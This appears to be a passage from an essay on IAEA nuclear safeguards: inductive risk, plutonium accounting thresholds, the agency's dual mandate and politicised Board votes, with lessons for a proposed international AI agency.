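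Douglas later objected that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. In practice the series can stop fairly soon. A team that is unsure about the rat livers can count all the borderline growths as cancers, then count none of them, and publish both results. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that the errors from each stage of a study add up to its total uncertainty, so a final estimate can include them. This works if somebody knows where the doubtful choices were. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, cites Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown's reply that a research project contains far too many such choices for scientists to pass them all on. The dispute is still open. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey, arguing in part that letting values into findings is hard to reconcile with other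 principles of science ethics.

Gregor Betz, another defender of value-free science, does not require scientists to give a probability. In a 2013 article he proposed that they weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Under its guidance, authors who cannot justify a probability give a range, and those who cannot justify a range give an order of magnitude or just the direction of change. An inspector could similarly report that a plant's books are 90 kilograms short and that the measurements could easily be wrong by that much, without concluding that anyone took the material.

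Elliott replies that a claim can become too weak to use. A regulator learns little from hearing that data provide evidence that a chemical "might possibly be carcinogenic". Scientists therefore have to balance safety from error against usefulness, and choosing that balance is again a value judgement. Steele reaches a similar conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, which argues that advisers cannot, in practice, avoid such judgements when they tell policy makers what they have found.

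Schurz would let scientists give advice that is conditional on the listener's values. Suppose seismologists put the chance of a major earthquake in the next few days at 5 per cent. By the rule above, anyone who thinks being indoors during the earthquake is more than 19 times as bad as a needless evacuation should leave. The seismologists can say that, but they should not say "there will be no earthquake". After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, an Italian court sentenced members of an expert panel to six years in prison over reassurances given beforehand. An appeal court later acquitted all but one.

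Jeffrey, Betz and Schurz move the largest value judgement from the expert to the person who has to act, though they do not remove every one. This helps an agency like the IAEA, which has a Board whose job is to act. On paper, governments have already agreed to something very close to what Jeffrey wanted. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement from the early 1970s for safeguards under the NPT, requires the agency's technical conclusion to be a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant, with the limits of accuracy. Inspectors do not have to work out who took the material or whether it was for a bomb.

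### Eight thousand kilograms of plutonium

The gap between a plant's books and its stocktake, which the European Nuclear Society calls material unaccounted for, works out over an accounting period as:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

At a small plant, the gap between books and stock may be a kilogram or two. The hard cases are large reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives figures for an example. Used fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. The gap at such plants is typically 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through.

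If the higher figure, 80 kilograms, is treated as the standard deviation of the measurement error, the books will be off by more than 80 kilograms in either direction in about one year out of three, even if nobody steals anything. The inspectors need an alarm level, a shortfall above which they treat the gap as suspicious. If they are willing to accuse an honest plant in 5 per cent of years, standard statistical tables put the alarm level at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. A thief who took exactly 132 kilograms would escape half the time, since the measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 263 kilograms in total.

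If they tolerate false alarms in only 1 per cent of years, the alarm level rises to 2.326 standard deviations, and everything that depends on it changes too.

| False alarms the inspectors accept | Alarm level | Smallest loss they detect 95% of the time | Chance of detecting a 263 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of years | 132 kg | 263 kg | 95% |
| 1% of years | 186 kg | 318 kg | 83% |

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kilograms. The losses in the table are 33 and 40 times as large. With the alarm set at 132 kilograms, a theft of 8 kilograms has about a 6 per cent chance of setting it off, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is stolen. Inspectors would have to cut the measurement error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent to detect a loss of 8 kilograms as reliably as the 263 kilograms in the table's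 first row. Cochran concluded that a government with a large plant under safeguards could take a significant quantity in about a month without being detected, unless somebody informed on it.

In practice, inspectors take stock more than once a year, and they use seals and cameras to watch the places where plutonium could leave. These measures make theft much harder than the table suggests, but they add false alarms, because cameras fail and seals break for innocent reasons.

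Inspectors cannot determine by measurement whether to accept false alarms in 5 per cent of years or in 1 per cent. Kaivanto and Steel describe how to work backwards from such a choice to the values that would justify it, using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to set the cut-off for a diagnostic test. The calculation needs a base rate, meaning how common the danger is before anyone measures. Suppose that one plant in a hundred has lost 263 kilograms and the other ninety-nine have lost nothing. A measured shortfall of 132 kilograms is halfway between the two cases and equally likely in either, so the probability of a loss stays at 1 per cent. Setting the alarm at that level makes sense for someone who thinks a missed loss is 99 times as bad as a false accusation. At 186 kilograms the probability of a loss is almost 9 per cent, and setting the alarm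 there makes sense for someone who thinks a missed loss is only about 10 times as bad.

This does not show what the people who chose the alarm level thought. As Kaivanto and Steel note, researchers have pointed out that people often choose a threshold out of habit or convenience. But the choice affects the plant and whoever might live near the bomb in the same way, whether or not anyone thought about it.

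The right alarm level also depends on the base rate. If one plant in ten has lost material, an alarm at 132 kilograms is right if a missed loss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, not 99 times. An agency that cares equally about errors in every country should therefore use a lower alarm level where it has more reason for suspicion. The accused government would call that discrimination. A single alarm level is impartial in the ordinary sense, but it means the agency demands stronger evidence in some countries than its own view of the two errors would justify.

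### Where the eight kilograms came from

INFCIRC/153 gives the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, but it does not define "timely" or "significant". The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, spent several years defining them. In 1977 the group gave the agency numbers for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The experts were therefore quite open about the trade-off between missed diversions and false alarms. According to Cochran, they described the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis. The agency later put them in its official glossary.

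For highly enriched uranium the figure is 25 kilograms. In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, to object that the quantities were much too high. They wanted the agency to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would bring plutonium down to 1 kilogram. Their estimates of what a bomb needs vary with the skill of the builders and the size of the explosion:

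| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, high skill | Enriched uranium, low skill | Enriched uranium, high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 5 kg |

The agency's 8 kilograms is fairly reasonable for a beginner who wants a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and who wastes some plutonium while making it, which the agency's definition explicitly allows for. One kilogram is right for an expert who would settle for a much smaller explosion. Physicists can say how much plutonium each design takes, but not which builder the inspectors should plan for. That depends on how bad a one-kiloton explosion in a city would be, compared with the cost and intrusion of looking for every missing kilogram. Still, the wording of the agency's glossary supports Cochran and Paine. It defines a significant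 quantity as one for which the possibility of a bomb "cannot be excluded", and by their estimates that possibility can't be excluded at 3 kilograms either.

The agency's deadlines have a similar history. It estimates how long a government would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming all the equipment is ready and tested. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, the estimate is 7 to 10 days. Cochran found this sound because he calculated that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in 9 days or less in July 1945. Yet the agency's goal is to detect a diversion of such material within a month, and the parts could be finished weeks before then. For plutonium in used fuel, the estimate is 1 to 3 months and the goal is 3 months. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first, the estimate is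 3 to 12 months and the goal is a year.

Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling. Weekly inspections would be expensive, and he reports that the agency's limited resources and member states' resistance kept inspections less frequent than even the existing goals required. He also thought the time available was too short to be much use. On his account, better measurement would not have been enough, because even if inspectors caught the diversion at once, the bomb parts would exist before the staff could write a report and the Board could send it to the Security Council.

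### What counts as enrichment

The significant quantity is partly a definition, and Elliott describes a separate argument that definitions bring values into science. An economist studying whether a country is doing well can use its gross domestic product or the UN's Human Development Index, which also counts health and education. Even if the economist calculates correctly and states which measure the result depends on, someone still had to choose the measure. An AI agency would make the same kind of choice when it defined a dangerous capability.

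In diplomacy, governments can also stretch or shrink a technical term while its official definition stays the same. In 2022, the political scientist Sidra Hamidi and the nuclear verification specialist Chantell Murphy published a study of how the George W. Bush administration handled technical terms, including enrichment. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and official definitions limit it to a very specific set of physical processes. But when diplomats argued over what Iran had to do to "suspend" its enrichment-related activities, the Bush administration insisted on a broad reading. The agreement Iran made with Britain, France and Germany in Paris in November 2004 also covered making centrifuge parts and converting uranium into other chemical forms, neither of which enriches uranium.

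Reprocessing, by contrast, is defined broadly enough to cover many ways of treating used fuel. South Korea, an American ally, wanted to develop pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt and an electric current to recover plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements. The Bush administration wanted to help, so it interpreted "reprocessing" narrowly. Some American officials maintained that pyroprocessing didn't count because the plutonium never comes out pure. The physicists Edwin Lyman and Frank von Hippel objected in 2008 that the mixture was not radioactive enough to be much of an obstacle to anyone who wanted the plutonium for a bomb.

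Hamidi and Murphy think it is too simple to say that Washington decided whom it trusted and then picked the reading to match. Politics shaped how officials read the definitions, but arguments about the technology also limited which readings they could defend. A government that wants to say pyroprocessing is not reprocessing has to explain what the process does to plutonium, and outside chemists can check the explanation. By 2011 a US official was saying in public that pyroprocessing is reprocessing. Hamidi and Murphy also argue that a better definition would not have settled the conflict, because Iran and the United States disagreed about whether Iran should have the technology.

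The historian Gabrielle Hecht has studied an earlier step, which is how things come to count as nuclear. Her work on African uranium mines shows that the label depends on politics and commerce as well as physics. The IAEA's founders wrote a rule that gives Board seats to the members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of raw uranium. This helped South Africa, a large producer, get a seat. But the agency's safeguards rules of the 1960s excluded mines and ore-processing plants from the definition of a principal nuclear facility, so uranium mining did not bring in inspectors.

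### From the ledger to the whole country

In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency had used accounting to look for material missing from declared plants, a method that could not find undeclared ones. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist whose doctoral thesis was on the agency, sees this failure as the point when the IAEA had to change its idea of knowledge.

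The IAEA keeps its technical authority although governments often accuse it of being political. Weichselbraun argues that, before Iraq, this authority came from what she calls bureaucratic objectivity. People trusted findings because inspectors produced them by counting and recording, which left little visible room for opinion. After Iraq, accounting became only one part of a wider evaluation. Inspectors now identify the "technically plausible" routes by which a country could get a bomb, then look for signs of them. They need analysts who know the country's language and industry and who collect information on its factories, laboratories and research. In its description of the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) notes that safeguards now place more emphasis on the "State as a whole".

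Weichselbraun found that member states have viewed the analysts' work with deep suspicion. This is understandable, because a government can recalculate a plutonium balance and question the accuracy of the scales, but it has a harder time rebutting an overall impression of its industry. The agency still has a good reason for the change, since checking only the accounting records would have meant passing Iraq again. It gave up some of the appearance of objectivity to make fewer dangerous mistakes, and that choice was a judgement about which errors are worse.

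The wider evaluation also affects the counting. Under the glossary rules that Cochran quotes, once the agency has concluded from that evaluation, rather than from scales or cameras, that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may allow itself more time to detect a diversion there. Inspectors can then visit that country's plants less often than identical plants elsewhere.

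## Does promoting a technology compromise the agency that polices it?

The IAEA Secretariat decides how often to inspect a country's nuclear plants and also helps that country use nuclear technology. Critics of nuclear power have long called this dual mandate to promote and police a technology a conflict of interest. Similarly, a food inspector whose employer also wanted to increase restaurant sales would have a motive to overlook health violations.

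Article II of the IAEA's Statute gives the agency both duties. The first sentence requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. The second requires it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. Article III lists safeguards fifth among the agency's jobs, after research, supplying materials, exchanging information and training scientists.

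The IAEA's promotional work was never purely technical, even on paper. Before the Board approves a project, it must consider whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the agency is distributing its resources equitably, and the special needs of the "under-developed areas of the world." Engineers can judge feasibility, but equity is one of the distributive questions that Majone reserved for politicians.

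The 1957 bargain of help in return for inspection carried over into the NPT. The treaty widened the duty to accept safeguards, and its Article IV recognises members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them cooperation in using it.

The IAEA's Statute funds safeguards and technical assistance separately. It counts safeguards as an administrative expense, which the Board divides among all members on a scale modelled on the UN's, and a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. For project materials and equipment, the agency charges the recipients or draws on voluntary contributions. In practice, mandatory contributions cover safeguards and voluntary ones cover technical assistance (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-24*). This gives the inspectors some protection, because a government that dislikes an inspection still owes its share of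 the cost. But technical assistance, which attracted most poorer members to the agency, depends on the generosity of richer ones. The poorer members' lobby, the Group of 77, still campaigns for more emphasis on technical cooperation (Davenport, 2022, *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*).

### Did the agency need both missions?

*Inspectors for Peace* (2022), by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, is the first independent book-length history of the IAEA. It argues that the agency's dual role of promoting and policing nuclear technology, which looks like its greatest weakness, contributed to its success. In the 1950s hardly anyone wanted inspectors. Developing countries saw them as a form of "great power imperialism", and industrial countries feared for their trade secrets. Davenport notes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first inspection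 in 1962. Governments joined because they wanted reactors, isotopes and training. By the time the NPT needed verification, the agency already had a large and varied membership that did not regard it simply as a superpower tool.

The IAEA's founders assumed that weapons were a political subject and civilian uses a technical one. Roehrlich considers the purely technical agency "a myth that everybody knew was a myth", but one that members had to keep up if the agency was to do its job. American and Soviet experts could meet in Vienna to discuss reactor physics when their governments could agree on little else. Members also used the distinction against each other. *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich* (Reyes, 2024) highlights her remark that calling something political was often another way of disagreeing with it.

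In the roundtable that Rentetzi and colleagues published, three historians review Roehrlich's book and she replies. Akira Kurosaki, a specialist in Japan's nuclear policy, raises the most serious objection. He grants that it is reasonable for a historian to measure the agency's success as Roehrlich does, by its survival and acceptance rather than by the number of bombs it prevented. But he asks whether the agency would really have lost its importance if it had restricted access to nuclear technology. The book does not say how the agency's leaders assessed that risk, or how much the promise of help mattered to governments that joined and stayed.

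Roehrlich answers that this is "mostly an academic question", since the IAEA's Statute rests on both sharing and denial, and an agency that dropped either would lose some of its members. That is a fair answer for the IAEA, but it is less useful to anyone designing a new agency, who can still choose what its statute says.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a partial test of whether inspection can work without promotion. Nearly every state belongs to it and accepts its inspections, although it runs only a modest assistance programme. Its treaty does give states another incentive to join, because members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. States seem to need some kind of reward for accepting inspections, but the inspecting agency does not have to promote the industry itself.

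The other two reviewers point to gaps in the book where a conflict of interest would be easiest to see. Toshihiro Higuchi notes that it says relatively little about a second dual mandate, promoting nuclear power while setting standards for its safety. Melina Antonia Buns finds the nuclear industry missing from the book, though it has an obvious stake in both promotion and safety standards. Reyes is less impressed than any of them with the agency's survival. He describes an organisation that the great powers designed never to hold them to account, and thinks its fear of seeming political hinders its work.

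The missions also compete for attention inside the agency. Roberts reports in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals sometimes slow the adoption of new safeguards tools, and that nobody has made clear whether assistance, safeguards or safety should come first.

### What the technical image covered

The American historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin agrees with Roehrlich that the agency's non-political status was a fiction, but draws a much harsher conclusion. He argues in *The Wretched Atom* (2021) that this fiction hid the agency's part in propaganda. Governments with large weapons programmes, above all the United States, paid for nuclear projects in poor countries. The agency then lent its authority to what he calls a cornucopian vision, in which the atom would cure disease, feed the hungry and make deserts bloom. Because nearly every country belonged to the agency,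 the vision also looked like a global consensus.

Hamblin's best example is plant breeding. Scientists can expose seeds to radiation to speed up mutation, then grow them and keep any plant with a useful new trait. By the 1960s scepticism had slowed this research in the United States. *Quickening nature's pulse* (Hamblin, 2015) shows that the IAEA kept supporting the field and its experts after they had lost favour elsewhere. In a summary of that essay, Hamblin wrote that the agency did so without evidence that atomic agriculture was worth the investment. In the early 1960s the IAEA also fought the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) for control of work in farming and health.

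The IAEA and the FAO now list more than 3,000 crop varieties that came from induced mutations, and farmers grow some of them widely. That doesn't settle whether the same money would have done more good in ordinary plant breeding, and a promoter of atomic methods has little reason to make that comparison. The IAEA had to find uses for atomic methods, while an agency devoted to food might have tried several methods and dropped the weaker ones.

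Most recipients wanted power stations, as Hamblin explains in Rorotoko's *The Wretched Atom* (2023), and critics complained of "white" atomic energy for electricity and "colored" atomic energy for farming and medicine. Japan and South Korea asked the United States for help with reactors, but American officials stalled. Later, governments in several regions used the language of peaceful atoms for their own purposes, sometimes to hide a bomb programme.

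Roehrlich and Hamblin can both be right, since an image that lets rivals cooperate can also hide what they are selling. Their histories cast more doubt on the agency's aims than on its measurements, because it could exaggerate what irradiated seeds would do for farmers and still weigh plutonium accurately.

### Help that can end in a bomb

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, while the IAEA inspector Dimitri Perricos was visiting the country. Reyes writes that Perricos noticed people smirking at his hotel that morning and learned why from the newspapers. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research, with heavy water from the United States. The IAEA had supplied neither, but the test showed that peaceful assistance could contribute to a weapon.

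Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, asked whether the IAEA's own assistance also makes countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier research had concentrated on deals between governments and left out the most widely available source of help, the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme. Brown and Kaplow compared statistics on that help with countries' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to pursue weapons, by a margin large enough to matter in practice.

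The finding is awkward for the IAEA, but it doesn't prove that the help caused the programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for training in handling uranium. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth, rivals and alliances, but not easily for its secret intentions. The finding still suggests that requests for fuel-cycle help deserve more suspicion than requests for cancer clinics.

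Other scholars doubt that assistance is so dangerous. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) attributes the small number of new nuclear powers to policy interventions by officials who feared that energy programmes would lead to bombs, which made their fear "a self-defeating prophecy". If that is correct, inspections are part of the reason the link between reactors and bombs is weak, and a country that kept the reactors but dropped the inspections would run a greater risk than the record implies.

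Even a firm estimate of how much assistance raises the risk of weapons programmes would not settle whether to offer it in exchange for inspections. Suppose that 100 countries each have a 1 in 500 chance per year of starting a programme, and that assistance doubles the chance. The average number of new programmes would rise from one to two every five years. The bargain would still be worthwhile if inspections stopped more than one programme in that time, provided the programmes are equally dangerous. The number that inspections stop is much harder to estimate than the effect of assistance, because nobody has observed the world without the bargain.

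### Reassurance after accidents

Promoting nuclear power conflicts less with safeguards than it first appears to, because a secret bomb programme is bad publicity for nuclear power. But bad news about reactor safety directly damages the industry the agency promotes, so the public has more reason to distrust the agency's reassurances about accidents.

Soviet officials kept the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl quiet, and the IAEA learned of it only three days later. The agency's attempts to calm the public then backfired, according to Higuchi's account of Roehrlich's book in Rentetzi and colleagues. Critics accused the agency of putting nuclear power ahead of health, and it eventually made its promotional work less prominent. It also began to promote nuclear power as clean energy rather than as a means to modernity and development.

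Chernobyl drew new attention to a 1959 agreement between the IAEA and the WHO. It requires each organisation to consult the other when planning work in which the other has a substantial interest, and to try to settle the matter by mutual agreement. Anti-nuclear campaigners read this as a veto that lets the IAEA, which promotes nuclear power, block research on radiation and health. Some of them kept a vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva for years. The WHO replies that the agreement expressly preserves its right to do all kinds of health work and that it has never submitted to a veto.

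The death estimates for Chernobyl partly support each side. In 2005 a group of UN bodies that included the IAEA and the WHO announced that up to 4,000 people in the most heavily exposed groups could eventually die from the radiation. The next year the WHO published an estimate of about 9,000, which also covered some five million people in less contaminated areas. A WHO under the IAEA's control would hardly have published the higher number, but the lower one had already made the headlines. The two figures differ mainly in whom they count, and laboratory work cannot settle that choice.

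In July 2023 the IAEA reported on Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima power station into the sea over several decades. Treatment removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen, so the operator dilutes the water before releasing it. The agency's task force, which included a Chinese expert, concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that the radiation would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. Protests followed, and Roehrlich singles out those in South Korea in her reply to Rentetzi and colleagues.

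China's government objected most strongly. Its foreign ministry complained that the report did not fully reflect the views of all the experts, and that Japan had asked for a review of one option after choosing it, which excluded alternatives such as long-term storage. It added that an agency whose job is to promote nuclear technology was not the right body to judge long-term effects on the ocean and human health. When the release began on 24 August, China banned Japanese seafood.

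Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the agency's report on Japan's release of treated water from Fukushima scientifically impeccable. He also wrote in its foreword that the release was a national decision by Japan, and that the report was neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of it. The agency's safety standards require an activity to do more good than harm overall, and the agency left it to Japan's government to show that the release met this requirement.

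Only the first of these Chinese complaints concerns the findings, and China did not produce measurements that refuted them. The complaint about alternatives is sound but limited, since an accurate review can still help a government by covering only the question that suits it. Events also suggest that the dispute was about more than water. In September 2024 Japan agreed to let China and other countries take their own samples under the IAEA's supervision. China partly lifted its ban on Japanese seafood the following June, then stopped imports again in November 2025 during a quarrel over Taiwan. Letting the sceptics take samples did more than the 2023 report to narrow the technical dispute, but it could not protect the seafood trade from other disputes between the two countries.

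### How the United States separated the two jobs

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission a dual mandate to encourage a private nuclear industry and to license its reactors. By the early 1970s the commission had lost much of its credibility as a regulator, partly because some of its own scientists testified that superiors had pressured them over their doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, assigning licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

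The separation helped less than its supporters had hoped. Much of the new commission's staff came from the old one. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the commission regulated. In 2024, Congress moved partway back toward promotion by ordering the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

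An international agency would also find it harder to separate promotion from regulation. An American power company can't withdraw from the jurisdiction of the United States, so Congress could take the promoters out of the regulator and still have every company under regulation. A state, however, can leave a treaty or decline to sign it. The IAEA therefore keeps its inspectors and promoters in separate departments under one Director General. This prevents the same official from awarding a project and inspecting it, but the Director General is still responsible for both the agency's popularity and its bad news.

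### Sharing AI in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes copying the dual mandate. Its International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether companies and data centres meet them, and spread the benefits of AI by helping countries acquire skills and computing power. The paper adapts the wording of Article II, so the agency would "accelerate and enlarge" what advanced AI contributes to peace, health and prosperity while trying to ensure that nobody develops or deploys it unsafely. It would not seek to prevent the development of advanced AI.

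The plan would start with national AI institutes comparing their test results. Common standards would come next, followed by remote monitoring and eventually trial inspections of data centres. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would provide the incentive by barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks this supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one, because many of its steps depend on only one to three companies worldwide. He accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.

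The chip bargain would probably work best on countries that want to build large data centres but can't make the chips themselves. The nuclear bargain also won over states that lacked the technology, but an AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, which already have it. American companies design the leading chips and China is building its own supply, so promising either country a share of the benefits would offer it little. They might accept inspection to see into each other's laboratories, as rivals do in arms control, but that motive doesn't depend on the agency promoting anything.

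Sharing could still bring in everyone else, and in one respect it would be safer than sharing nuclear technology. A provider can give a country access to an AI model over the internet without handing over the model, then watch for misuse and cut off the service, whereas a country that receives a reactor keeps it. Recipients may dislike this control because it leaves them dependent on whoever runs the computers. A copy of the model would give them independence, but no inspector could be sure of getting it back.

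China has meanwhile focused first on AI's benefits. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that the organization aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", and Guterres, who attended, said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Xinhua mentions no inspectors and no power to test models.

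The early IAEA was also mostly a development agency, and its safeguards role grew later, so the new organisation could follow the same path. But according to Hamblin's history, the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s to countries whose friendship it wanted, and a multilateral agency made the offer look less American. China could gain in the same way from an AI organisation based in Shanghai. The training and equipment would be no less useful to Laos, but it would be harder for the organisation to act later as a neutral inspector, particularly of American companies.

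### When some members want less of the technology

Promoting a technology seems neutral only to people who want more of it. Austria, which hosts the IAEA, voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum and has never run a commercial reactor. Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Both countries still help fund the agency, whose Statute commits it to enlarging the contribution of atomic energy. They accept this because no one forces them to build nuclear power stations, much of the agency's assistance goes to medicine, farming and water, and they want its inspections.

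Opponents of rapid AI development may find a similar compromise harder to accept. Some worry about jobs or surveillance, which a country can partly deal with through its own laws. Others, such as the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a catastrophe that would reach everyone, no matter where the system is built. No country could opt out of such a disaster the way Austria can refuse a reactor. From this point of view, accepting a duty to accelerate advanced AI in exchange for inspectors increases the danger they are supposed to watch.

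Dropping the duty to promote would not make the agency neutral either. An agency that counted only harms would have no reason to notice a medicine that arrived two years late, and poorer countries could reasonably see it as a way for countries that have AI to keep others from getting it. The agency could limit its promotion to uses that hardly anyone opposes, such as tools for diagnosing disease that run on existing models, and leave out help with training more powerful ones. Belfield's mandate goes further, since it covers the most advanced models.

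The choice of mission can also affect the findings. An inspector who thinks a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm should raise the alarm when the probability of danger reaches 10 per cent. But the agency may have promised its members access to the model under test, so that a false alarm also holds up clinics and schools that were counting on it. If that makes a false alarm twice as bad, the inspector should wait until the probability passes 18 per cent. No one has bribed the inspector or altered a test score, and the clinics are a legitimate concern. Still, a government that never wanted the model would have no reason to accept the higher threshold.

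## What do the IAEA's politicized episodes show?

Since the 1970s, governments that dislike what the IAEA does have often complained that it has become political, but they have said this about very different events. The complaint could mean that inspectors distorted a finding to suit a powerful country. It could also mean that board members received an accurate finding and voted with their allies, or that a government used an accurate finding to justify something the agency never proposed, such as an air strike. Only a distorted finding would show that the agency's technical work is unsound.

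Political votes on the IAEA's Board are hard to judge because governments sit there partly to make political choices, such as whether to give a country more time. But under the Statute they also decide whether non-compliance has occurred, which is a question of fact and law. Every Board member can vote on that question, including the accused country's enemies and business partners, whom a court would not allow to sit as judges.

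### Seats and credentials

South Africa helped found the IAEA and for twenty years held the Board seat that the Statute reserves for Africa's most advanced nuclear country. In 1976 the General Conference, where opponents of apartheid had a majority, asked the Board to reconsider South Africa's seat. In June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt, over Western objections. The objectors were right under the Statute's test, because South Africa produced uranium on a large scale and had built a pilot enrichment plant, while Egypt had one small research reactor. In 1979 the General Conference also rejected the South African delegates' credentials, which certify that delegates represent their government, although nobody doubted that these delegates did.

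The majority used technical and procedural rules to pass a moral judgement on apartheid. Keeping the South African government as Africa's designated member would not have looked neutral to most Africans either. South Africa went on to build six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled before joining the NPT in 1991. Losing the seat probably did not make it easier to build them, because South Africa had kept its enrichment plant closed to inspectors while it was still on the Board.

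The dispute over Israel began in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors had found no sign that Iraq was diverting material. At the September 1982 General Conference, a motion to suspend Israel failed, but delegates rejected Israel's credentials for that session by 41 votes to 39. *Echoes of the Past* (Castelli, 2025) describes how American diplomats lobbied delegates one by one, even in the café where they gathered before the session, and warned that the United States might disengage from the agency.

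After the credentials vote, the United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, walked out and suspended its participation. It returned in February 1983, once the Director General had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. South Africa and Israel both lost their credentials for reasons unrelated to their paperwork, but only Israel had a protector that could endanger the agency's finances. In both disputes governments fought over who could take part, and no inspector changed a finding.

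### South Korea's lasers and Iran's centrifuges

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10 per cent uranium-235 on average and 77 per cent at most. South Korean scientists had also separated 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. The uranium came to less than a millionth of a significant quantity and the plutonium to less than a ten-thousandth. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, called the experiments a matter of serious concern. In November the Board agreed with him, welcomed South Korea's cooperation and closed the discussion without a vote. It did not find non-compliance or report the case to the Security Council.

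Iran fared differently. ElBaradei had reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, including uranium imports and centrifuge tests. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions.

The Board's defenders can point to substantial differences between the two cases. Iran was building a plant for some 50,000 centrifuges, its government ran the programme, and officials changed their story as inspectors uncovered more. South Korea came forward itself, its government said the scientists had acted on their own, and inspectors saw no sign that the work had continued. Critics reply that South Korea's most enriched sample was much closer to weapons grade than anything Iran had then admitted making. South Korea had also turned down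 earlier requests to visit the laser laboratory. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department at the time, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance as well.

Goldschmidt's argument is more persuasive. The differences between the two cases are good reasons to treat Iran more severely, but they don't bear on whether South Korea broke its agreement. The Board could have found both countries in breach and still treated Iran more severely. By not finding South Korea in breach, it gave Iran a complaint about double standards that Iran has used ever since.

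The timing of the Iranian case also depended more on diplomacy than on evidence. The 2003 report already contained the facts behind the 2005 finding. Britain, France and Germany spent most of the 22 months in between negotiating with Iran, and the Board voted after Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant. Lobbying affected the vote count too. Stephen Rademaker, a former US official, said in 2007 that Washington had "coerced" India's votes against Iran, when India wanted a nuclear trade deal with the United States. But Iran had broken its agreement, whatever India's reasons for its votes, and the staff had reported both countries' breaches in detail.

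### Iraq, 2003

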